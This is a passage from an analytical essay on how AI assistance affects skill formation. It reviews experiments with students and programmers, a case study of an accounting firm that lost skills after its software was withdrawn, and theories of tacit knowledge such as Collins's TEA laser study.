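The Trio quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't show whether the gap would last. Bergh and Vassar gave 55 first-year computing students three short programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then quizzed them immediately and again 48 hours later. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for the others, but remembered less about them. They scored 41% against 53% on the immediate quiz and 39% against 52% on the later one.

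The gap barely changed, which suggests the ChatGPT users learned less to begin with and did not forget faster. However, the students answered the same questions both times, so the first quiz gave everyone some practice for the second. Bergh and Vassar also mention a conflicting result from an earlier experiment with Python beginners, which found no significant effect of AI on retention, either immediately or a week later.

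Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, since an agent leaves people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent, based on GPT-4.1, that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave them generic snippets of no more than five lines. The study had no group without AI because the researchers thought they couldn't enforce a ban.

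Students with the agent produced more complete games in less time, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Some of those questions asked which pieces of code were in the program, which favors anyone who typed them. The students scored lower on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the site would behave if a given piece of code changed, which are arguably the closest to debugging. This fits poorly with the Trio result, where debugging suffered most.

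Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, using only the limited chatbot. The students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, because they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues calculate that the agent users would have done worse if both groups had started with equally good code. That calculation deserves less weight than the direct comparison, because students who got a game fully working with only the chatbot were probably stronger or more determined in ways that a short test of background knowledge would not fully measure.

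How closely people reviewed the agent's work may also matter. Seven students who accepted its changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while six who let changes through without approving them averaged 62%. But the careful reviewers also knew more at the start.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) roughly estimated how much understanding people lose when they write code with AI. They asked 35 people, from students to professional developers, to write one short function alone and another with a chat assistant, then planted four errors in each. People found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, in an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds, and 80% in the code they had made with AI, in an average of 2 minutes 33 seconds. Several said that mistakes they made while writing had shown them where to look.

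Writing the function took nearly 25 minutes on average without the assistant and under 15 with it. People who used the assistant saved about ten minutes but later lost half a minute and some accuracy, which seems worthwhile for one small function. Three participants had noticed little difference in their own understanding but expected the difference to grow with larger programs, where an error in one file may come from another file that nobody has read.

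These last two experiments measured how well people understood a particular program, whereas the Trio quiz tested knowledge they could apply to other programs. Someone can forget how their own game works and still know how to build one, and a student who has studied one finished program closely may still be unable to write another.

Students' understanding can recover when instructors check for it. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a software course in which, midway through, the students who relied most on AI understood very little of their code. Instructors pointed this out to those teams, and understanding generally improved over the following weeks. Some teams improved while still using AI heavily. The course had no comparison group, so the improvement may have had other causes.

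### What the fraction trials can show

The first trial by Liu and colleagues is the weakest part of their often-cited evidence that minutes of AI use damage people's abilities. Its flawed screening removed 43 of the 163 people working alone, roughly the weakest quarter of the comparison group, but only 6 of the 191 with AI.

In the second trial, which screened people beforehand, the exclusion rates were nearly equal at 12% and 13%. As a further check, Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had answered all three screening problems correctly. Those who had worked alone solved 85% of the final problems, and those who had used AI solved 78%. The reported counts of people excluded and kept don't quite add up, but the mismatch is only a few people and is unlikely to explain the result.

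A difference in the instructions may matter more. Liu and colleagues strongly encouraged the people working alone to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave no such advice to those with AI. When the assistant was removed, the people who had worked alone probably still had their notes in front of them, while the AI group may have had nothing to write on. That could explain part of the six- or seven-point gap. One of the three final problems was also an exact repeat from the practice stage, which gave an advantage to people who had worked it out by hand.

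People who mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the screening problems. The final problems were harder. Each screening problem took one step, while two of the three final problems took two or three. People who had worked alone did about as well on both tests, most likely because they had just practised problems like the final ones. The AI users' drop is what you would expect if they had missed that practice, so it need not mean they lost skill they already had.

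The evidence for lower persistence is mixed. The best evidence comes from the third trial, on reading, where 168 people remained after screening. But Liu and colleagues counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, so the skip rates include quick guesses. They suggest that working alone feels slower and less worthwhile after a run of instant answers. Their explanation may be right, but everyone took the final test immediately after losing the assistant, so the effect might fade by the next morning.

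### When AI help did no harm, or taught something

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Fan reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A third group used a tutor built on the same model that gave hints but withheld solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable harm.

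Because the researchers assigned students to each version at random, this is much stronger evidence than the patterns in the Trio study. It shows that how a tool gives help can matter, even when the underlying model is the same. But finding no detectable harm doesn't establish a benefit, and the study could have missed a small loss. The students' large improvement in practice clearly did not carry over fully to the exam.

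Some learners have gained from AI. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 students took a supervised test without AI. Students who had previously been given access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations. But Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

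The main evidence from a real workplace comes from call centres. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied workers who answered customers' messages with an AI assistant, which helped newer and less skilled workers most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. That would be hard to explain if the tool had simply replaced their skill. But workers also get faster with experience, and speed doesn't show whether they handled unusual problems well.

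### What separates the cases

One difference is how much thinking people still did themselves. Students with the hint-giving tutor had to solve each problem themselves, while those with the ordinary chatbot could copy a solution. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study could also have copied, but the ones who gained most had asked for explanations.

The call-centre workers are harder to fit into this account, since an assistant that helps with replies does some of the thinking for them. A likely reason they still learned is that customers often ask the same questions. A worker who reads a good answer to a common billing question can reuse it tomorrow without having worked it out. The answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next, because the student needs to learn the method. Routine technical work involves both kinds of learning. A junior programmer may well remember the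 fix for a common error after seeing an assistant apply it once or twice, but the fix alone won't show them how to find the cause of an unfamiliar error.

AI's effect on learning also depends on what help people would have had without it. The Trio programmers had instructions, examples and web search, and Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after each mistake. Those are good conditions for learning. A new call-centre worker may have had little teaching, in which case even ready-made answers could be an improvement.

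Prior knowledge probably matters too. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers, who later did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

Less help is not always better. A semester-long trial with 329 students, described by Fan, Alsaiari and colleagues, compared different kinds of AI feedback. Students who received specific instructions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who received only prompts to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best. Many beginners couldn't turn a general question into an improvement. Revising an assignment is only a step towards learning, but a student who gets stuck and gives up won't learn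 much.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to distinguish asking for help from handing over the thinking. They had 124 people use logical clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with optional help from a simulated AI assistant, then alone again. Each time people asked for help, they learned one object's correct place and lost a fraction of a point. People randomly assigned a smaller penalty asked for more help on average, although the evidence for this difference was weak by the usual statistical standards.

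All three groups got faster at the puzzles. People without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. You would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the difference between the first and last groups was not significant at the 5% level, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. In the final round all three groups were about equally accurate, though the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-help group.

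People who spent a larger share of their time working before asking improved more, with one extra minute in 20 going with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. This supports the common advice to try a problem before asking for the solution, but it is only an association, since people decided for themselves how long to try. The number of requests didn't predict how much people improved.

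Fan points out that this problem affects the whole field. Researchers have randomly assigned what an assistant offers, such as hints or solutions, but in the experiments Fan reviews, they never assigned how much people thought for themselves. Students can click through hints without reading them or study a full solution line by line, so the type of help doesn't determine how much they think. The idea that AI harms learning when it replaces the learner's own thinking fits most of the results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

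### What nobody has measured

Becoming good at a job takes months or years, but most of these experiments lasted about an hour. Yao studied the longest period, using records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed these habits more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference equal to roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

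Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to replace practice. The habits are an uncertain sign of AI use, though. They became more common as AI coding tools spread, but the change didn't clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. Users might also have chosen easier problems.

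Fan calls the larger problem the stock–formation gap. The "stock" is the skill that people already have, and "formation" is the process of gaining it. To measure formation, you test someone without AI before and after a period of use:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Here K₀ is their unassisted skill at the start and K₁ their unassisted skill at the end, including what they remember after a delay and can apply to new problems. AI companies' records of millions of conversations show what people asked for and got, but not K₀ or K₁. Those records also come disproportionately from skilled work. Fan compared 670 American occupations and found that AI was used for 12–13% of the work, on average, in those that require a degree, and for less than 1% in those that require little preparation. Even in skilled occupations, the records don't show who is still learning.

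Experiments measure unassisted skill, but the largest in Fan's review had only about a thousand people. Fan argues that everyday use probably has smaller effects than those seen in trials, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and that detecting effects that small would take thousands of students. AI companies offer learning modes that give hints and ask questions, but Fan found no study published by mid-2026 that tested whether any of them improves learning.

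The quizzes also leave out anything people learned instead of the tested skill. A programmer who directs an agent all day may get better at planning a system or describing what it should do. None of the experiments above tested for that, so they could exaggerate the net loss. They don't show how hard it would be to catch up, either. Shen and Tamkin could give the programmers who had used AI another Trio task without it and measure how long they took to reach the others' level. If it took an afternoon, many employers would accept the loss. If it took months, or if people needed the skill before they had time to learn it, the loss would outweigh the hour saved at the start.

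## Why the loss goes unnoticed until the tool is gone

Employers can't weigh a loss of skill against the time saved until they notice the loss, and most have no routine way of noticing it. Managers count finished work, errors and complaints, which all depend on the worker and the tool together. They seldom ask anyone to do the job without the tool, which is the only direct way to measure unassisted skill.

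### How good results hide falling skill

Suppose a clerk catches 90% of the mistakes in a set of accounts and a program, working independently, catches 98%. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, of the mistakes. If the clerk's own rate falls to 50%, the two together still miss only 1%. A manager might never notice that change, but without the program the clerk would now miss 50% of the mistakes instead of 10%. If the program does the whole task, the clerk's skill has no effect on the results.

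Workers can misjudge themselves for the same reason. The quality of your work is a fair guide to your ability when you work without tools, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. The paper describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues with problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. AI raised people's scores by about three points, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. People often overrate themselves without AI too, so AI may not have caused the whole error.

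*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to an AI model did not recognise their decline in a later exam without it. Most people at work have even less chance to notice a decline, because they never sit such an exam.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed workplace account. It covers a firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees that does other companies' accounts. The paper uses pseudonyms for everyone involved, but the firm appears to be the one Lenharo describes.

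The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost over those years as depreciation. In this country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it builds up over the years until the figures no longer match and the cause is hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

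In 2008 the firm bought a program to do it. Accountants entered each asset's cost and how to depreciate it. The program calculated the rest, produced a report that matched the official tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, according to the University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024).

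The firm did take some precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, and the program could explain its calculations at the press of a key, though the accountants rarely used this feature. Amy and Mary were both legally responsible for clients' records. Amy often stopped listening during the internal training because the program already applied the new rules. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," she said. Mary copied the program's suggested replies to the tax office without thinking much about them.

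In 2015 senior managers replaced this program and the main accounting system with a single system, to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The colleague who had been teaching them disliked the decision and soon left.

The tax office and clients then began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, which the old program had done automatically. Amy said the accountants had not known that this needed doing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, adds that the people planning the new system had left the function out as a "luxury feature". The accountants had sent in requests for the new system, but did not ask for this function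 because they did not know about it.

The two papers differ on some of the timing. The later one says the firm used the program for seven years and the questions began some months after the change. The earlier one says the firm used it for more than a decade, quotes an accountant who said the discovery took a year, and reports that two years of allocations were missing.

### How the staff relearned the work

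The firm first paid the program's makers to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports. The accountants then taught themselves from the program's manual, the tax rules and clients' old records, which they could still open. They copied the program's finished forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards to see how it had calculated each figure. Managers ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so the next person would not have to start again.

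By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. Nobody timed the original learning or the relearning, so it is impossible to calculate how much faster the relearning was.

### What one case can show

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the program's maker and one at a national association of accounting firms. The researchers had come to ask about automation in general and heard about the lost skills by chance.

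The researchers never tested anyone's skill, and they held the first interviews about a year after the program was gone. The accountants were describing habits from years earlier and already knew the outcome. In the last round, the researchers' prepared questions included why the program had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases, which presupposes that it had. They had been more careful in the previous round, when they avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewee used it.

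Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and not all of them had a full skill to lose. In the 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that one accountant, whose words match Amy's, had never done fixed-asset work before the program arrived. That accountant failed to acquire the skill rather than losing it. Mary had also joined too late to learn the finer points by hand. The evidence that experienced people declined therefore rests mainly on Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, and John, the team leader. Tax law also changed almost every year, so Sue may have remembered the work as it was in 2008 and still not known the rules of 2015.

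The missing allocations are better evidence than anyone's memory because outsiders noticed them. They show that a competent firm can lose track of a necessary step for years while its results look excellent, but not how often this happens. Researchers have no reason to visit a firm that withdraws a program without trouble, so the published cases will tend to be the bad ones.

### The loop, link by link

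To explain the case, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted "shifting the burden", a pattern they take mainly from the management writer Peter Senge. In this pattern, a problem has a quick fix and a slower, more lasting remedy. The fix relieves the symptoms, so people put less effort into the remedy, and a side effect of the fix makes the remedy harder to use later. Their example is someone who is always tired and drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly. Senge accepts that quick fixes are sometimes necessary, but advises people to keep working on the remedy as well.

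The program immediately relieved the symptom at the firm, which was slow and tedious work. The remedy was careful practice, which makes the work easier only once people are good at it.

The researchers drew the side effect as a causal loop. A plus sign means that when the first factor increases, the second does too, and a minus sign means that when the first increases, the second decreases.

| Link | Sign | What happened at the firm |
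|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the program → complacency | + | The program kept getting things right, so the accountants stopped worrying about it |
| Complacency → attention to the work | − | They stopped following the steps, studying the rules and checking the reports |
| Attention to the work → skill | + | They forgot some of what they knew and did not learn new rules |
| Skill → difficulty of the work | − | Doing the work by hand became harder |
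| Difficulty of the work → reliance | + | They asked for the automation back |

Multiplying a loop's signs shows whether it amplifies or counteracts a change. This loop has two minus signs, so the product is positive and more reliance leads to still more reliance. A loop with one minus sign counteracts the change. For example, tedious work leads people to use the program, which makes the work less tedious.

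The researchers divide attention to the work into three parts: awareness of the activity (knowing which steps the program is carrying out), upkeep of competence (such as reading about changes in tax law), and checking the output. Each can weaken separately, so an accountant could keep up with the law and still have no idea how the program allocates a difference.

The managers were part of a second loop. The program freed accountants for other tasks, so the firm got more done with the same staff. Because managers saw better results and no problems, they had no business reason to insist on training. They required only one accountant to take outside courses and never assessed the others' knowledge of fixed assets. This made the accountants even less attentive. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst [the program's pseudonym] in use," John said.

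Automation complacency, as used here, means checking a tool's output less because it has usually been right. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term for the relaxed attitude that leads to less checking. The accountants had reason to check less. In their experience the program made no mistakes, so skipping a check did no visible harm. But nobody considered that checking also kept them in practice.

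The accountants' own descriptions support the second link well. The evidence is weakest for the last link, which closes the loop. While the program was running, nobody found the work any harder, and the program already did almost all of it, so the accountants could not have come to rely on it much more. They asked for more automation only after they had lost the program.

The loop may fit AI assistants better, because people decide task by task whether to use them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save on simple tasks, and that using it increased the overestimate and made them more likely to use it again. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) suggests why. People predicted their unaided times accurately but expected to be faster with AI than they were. AI made the tasks feel easier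 but saved no time. Reliance can therefore grow even in people who have lost no skill.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

A larger study bears on the link between trusting a tool and paying less attention. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools. Participants each described up to three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically while doing each one. They said they had in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

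Participants also rated, from one to five, how confident they were that AI could do the task. Each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (logistic regression coefficient −0.69, e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). For someone with an even chance of reporting it, one more point would lower that chance to about one in three. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

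In their written answers, some participants sound like the accountants. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage more professional and never thought to check the result, because the task was simple and the tool could obviously do it. Others gave reasons that don't necessarily imply complacency. A sales representative had a daily quota to meet and no time to consider the results, and a marketing writer left the checking to colleagues.

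These answers are weak evidence of what people did. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. A quick glance and an hour of checking can also produce the same answer to a yes-or-no question. People who are not paying attention are also unlikely to report it accurately.

Even if every answer were accurate, the survey would not show that confidence causes carelessness. People may be confident because the task is easy or because the AI does it well, and then less scrutiny is sensible. Lee and colleagues make no claim about causes. They also did not measure anyone's skill, so the survey does not directly show whether people who think less critically with AI become worse at working without it.

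### Where to break the loop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the best interventions would target the attention people give to their work. Explanations alone are unlikely to be enough, since the accountants ignored the ones the program offered. The explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look things up if they needed to.

Two of the researchers suggested stronger measures in an interview with Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*. Employers could regularly ask staff to justify the tool's results, hold workshops on unusual cases, or set up practice sessions without automation. Practice sessions seem the most useful because they maintain the skill and show how much of it is left, though employers would still have to decide which skills are worth the time.

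Another approach is to show people how they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that this kind of feedback led learners to hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant. The accounting researchers left the testing of their own suggestions to future studies.

A simple question might have revealed the loss at the firm earlier. After the change, Carol, who ran the accounting unit and knew fixed-asset work well, asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report. A manager could have asked the same question at any time in the previous seven years.

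### Whether the firm paid a fair price

Arguably, nothing went badly wrong. For seven years the firm's accountants worked faster, were happier and got fewer queries from the tax office, and they recovered the skill when they needed it. If the program saved 20 hours a month, for example, it saved 1,680 hours over seven years, roughly one person's working year. Relearning would have had to be very slow to cancel that out. Neither paper gives the real figures, but on hours alone the firm probably came out ahead.

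Some of the later trouble also had little to do with lost skill. One accountant who used to do a little fixed-asset work on the side now spent most of her time on it, but this work had been slow even for skilled accountants before 2008. On this view, the managers' mistake was removing a program that worked. John told the researchers that margins in the business were so thin that automation was the only way forward, and the firm later tried to add some automation to the new system.

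This argument is a convincing case for using the program, but a weaker defence of losing the skill without knowing it. If managers had known, they could have kept the missing function, persuaded the one trained accountant to stay, or started the courses before the change. The firm would still have had its seven years of savings and might have avoided the errors.

Clients were harmed too. They received wrong balance sheets, and one asked how it could trust the firm's figures again. An accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if the errors had not been fixed. The firm also needed some luck to recover. The program's makers were still in business and willing to help, the old records were still readable, and the accountants had months to learn.

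This firm chose when to withdraw its program, but users of AI tools may have less control over the timing, because an AI company can change or retire a model its customers depend on. Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers, gave Athow the example that after OpenAI moved users from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5, a prompt that had long worked might stop giving accurate results. Someone who no longer understands the task may not notice the errors.

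## Tacit knowledge and how it passes between people

The accountants could teach themselves fixed-asset work again because the tax rules, the program's manual and clients' old records contained most of what they needed. Tacit knowledge often leaves no such record, because people have not put it into words or cannot. When a tool takes over work that depends on this knowledge, a newcomer may have no documents or experienced people to learn from.

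### Polanyi and Ryle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes his slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", along with his example of recognising a face. You can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't say how you do it. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes how British police had witnesses build a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, though the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

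In Polanyi's explanation, skilled people rely on many details while attending to something else. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while watching the ball, and he misses if he looks at the bat instead. Similarly, medical students can read the symptoms of each disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognise them only by practising at the bedside under a teacher.

Polanyi argued that a teacher's description of a skill works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to find out what it refers to, and that in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher could not put into words.

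In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how, such as knowing how to swim, from knowing that, such as knowing that water boils at 100°C. He rejected the view that knowing how is just knowing the right rules and applying them. People can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well required a second rule, applying the second well would require a third, and so on forever. At some point a person must be able to do the thing without following another rule. Using even a perfect manual therefore takes some skill, although Ryle's argument doesn't show how much, or that the reader has to get it from an expert.

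### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Since the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists learn from one another. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates three kinds of knowledge that earlier writers, including himself, had treated as one.

| Kind | Why it stays unstated | Technical example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or don't realise that others need it | Which of two linked servers to restart first | Yes, a bit at a time |
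| Somatic | It depends on how human bodies and brains work | Touch-typing | In principle, but reading it would not give anyone the skill |
| Collective | It belongs to a group and changes with the group | How large a flaw in a finished product is acceptable | Not as far as Collins can foresee |

Thornton's paper reproduces Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle. To correct a lean, the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to v² ÷ α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of the lean. For the same lean at twice the speed, the radius should be four times as large. Nobody can ride by working this out, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. Writing down a somatic skill can therefore help an engineer build a machine even if it doesn't help a beginner learn the skill.

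*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, stresses that most skilled work involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge. For instance, a machine can do much of what a master baker does, but deciding how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what bakers and their customers accept. Collins argues that small steps from present knowledge will not explain such judgements, though he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody will ever explain them.

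Relational knowledge is the least mysterious of the three, and people often leave it unwritten because writing it down doesn't seem worth the effort. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer a "skeptical economist's guide" to how other economists use the term "tacit". Their caution is useful here because someone who calls knowledge tacit may only mean that nobody has documented it yet.

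### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure the electric current tends to jump across the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with pulses too short for an arc to form. It had a working device in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days.

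In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed the people there. He later interviewed staff at five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. One visit was often not enough, and people went home, built a laser that didn't work, and then phoned or visited again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

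Even the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes and suggested that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. The second laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British group had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

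The best-known detail comes from Collins's later accounts, including a 2021 interview in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A wire connects the laser's top electrode to a heavy capacitor, which stores charge. If the wire is too long, its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stops the laser from working. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, and some did so without knowing why it mattered.

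In that interview Collins says nobody succeeded without spending time in a laboratory that had a working laser. He is more cautious in the 1974 paper, where he counts phone calls as contact and accepts that somebody might one day succeed using published sources alone.

Some of the failures also had little to do with the limits of language. Early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article did include scale drawings and part numbers, and staff at an American university set out to build a laser from it, though they first phoned its authors to check the measurements. Collins now says that much of what the builders lacked was relational knowledge,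 which someone could have written down after working out what it was. He acknowledged in 1974 that a new, experimental field was unusually well suited to making his point.

Thornton objects on more basic grounds that if nobody knew the short wire mattered, the builders were passing on a feature of a design, and it is odd to call that knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, think the inventor of the raised frame probably had inductance in mind, in which case at least one person knew. But Thornton seems right about those who only copied it. A group can therefore keep a skill for years without any member understanding it, and can lose it by changing something that looked unimportant.

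In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) sees a tension between Collins's treatment of tacit knowledge as real and his other work, which emphasises how scientists agree on whether a disputed experiment has worked. The laser mostly avoids this difficulty because people could see that one worked when it made the laboratory wall smoke.

The study is small, but there are other cases. Collins (2001) describes how Russian scientists made measurements on sapphire crystals about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat them, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He cites similar findings from fields as different as veterinary surgery and nuclear weapons design.

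### Why routine work carries tacit knowledge

Someone who does an ordinary job hundreds of times learns things that no manual contains, particularly how much normal cases vary. Suppose that one restart in 50 produces an alarming but harmless error message. After ten restarts, a technician has only an 18% chance of having seen it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After 200, the chance is 98%. A newcomer can't tell this message from a sign of real trouble, but an experienced technician ignores it and pays attention when an unfamiliar one appears.

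The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart built a general account of expertise around this kind of familiarity. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) summarises its five stages. Novices follow explicit rules. Advanced beginners start to recognise patterns they have met before, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain. Competent performers choose a plan and use it to decide what to concentrate on. Proficient performers see at once what matters but still have to think about what to do. Experts in a familiar situation usually just act. A new nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one may notice from a patient's breathing or colour that something is wrong before the monitors register it.

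Critics think this account understates how much experts think. The psychologist Fernand Gobet argues that experts store thousands of familiar patterns, or chunks, and use them to guide a deliberate search through the possibilities. The philosophers John McDowell and Barbara Montero argue that conscious thought plays a larger part in expert action than the Dreyfus brothers allowed. Anders Ericsson, who studied elite performers, held that they reached that level through effortful practice on specific weaknesses, with feedback. Rousse, who has defended the model in print with Stuart Dreyfus, replies that experts do return to effortful practice when they want to improve.

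Gobet and the Dreyfus brothers both accept that experts need experience of many cases, whether it gives them intuition or a store of chunks. If Ericsson is right, however, the hundredth identical repair teaches very little, and an afternoon of well-chosen unusual cases could teach more. A worker could then hand most routine jobs to AI and lose little skill, as long as somebody organised such practice. Neither view supports an employer who removes the routine work and puts nothing in its place.

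Someone who notices something odd also has to investigate it. Some of the pilots in the simulator noticed the faulty altimeter but never checked it against the others.

### Asking an AI instead of a colleague

Colleagues often tell you things you did not ask about. If you ask how to restart a server, a colleague may ask why, realise that you are solving the wrong problem, and mention that the backup runs at noon. Collins uses the term "mismatched saliences" for cases where someone who knows a thing doesn't realise that you need it. Working beside people helps because they can see what you are about to do.

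A junior who asks an AI has to know what to ask, as did visitors to laser laboratories whose hosts answered questions but volunteered nothing. Unlike those hosts, an AI assistant volunteers a great deal, often more than a busy colleague would. But it can draw only on its training and on what it can look up or observe, so it can't pass on something a colleague saw and never recorded. Senior colleagues also miss the juniors' questions, which would show them which parts of the job nobody has explained.

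Rousse and Scapini describe an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya, who had three months to build a system for analysing revenue with software she had never used. She learned much of what she needed from ChatGPT once she began asking it for the steps instead of the finished product. When she couldn't work out how to structure her data, a financial controller in Mexico City she knew through a WhatsApp group walked her through his own approach. She said the chatbot could write code but could not tell her that her company's database needed a different design.

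Maya is a single anonymised client of one of the authors, and a newer model with direct access to the database might well have spotted the problem. Still, her story shows that people may use AI and colleagues for different things, and that someone with no colleagues to ask may look for some.

Human teachers have limits too, as the laser study shows. British universities avoided helping one another because they were competing. The one British laboratory that helped everybody became harder to reach as requests piled up, and one of the laser's inventors lost a year of development to conferences and lectures. An AI can answer the same question thousands of times without falling behind on other work. A junior whose seniors are overworked or secretive may learn more from an AI than from them.

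Schmidt (2012) argues in *The Trouble with 'Tacit Knowledge'* that sorting knowledge into kinds distracts researchers from how people teach one another at work. This criticism is also fair to much of the debate about AI. Researchers could give juniors the same set of problems, have half of them ask a colleague and half ask an AI, and record what each group learned beyond the answers.

### The case that AI can absorb tacit knowledge

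Some people think AI will rescue tacit knowledge instead of destroying it. Their argument has four premises:

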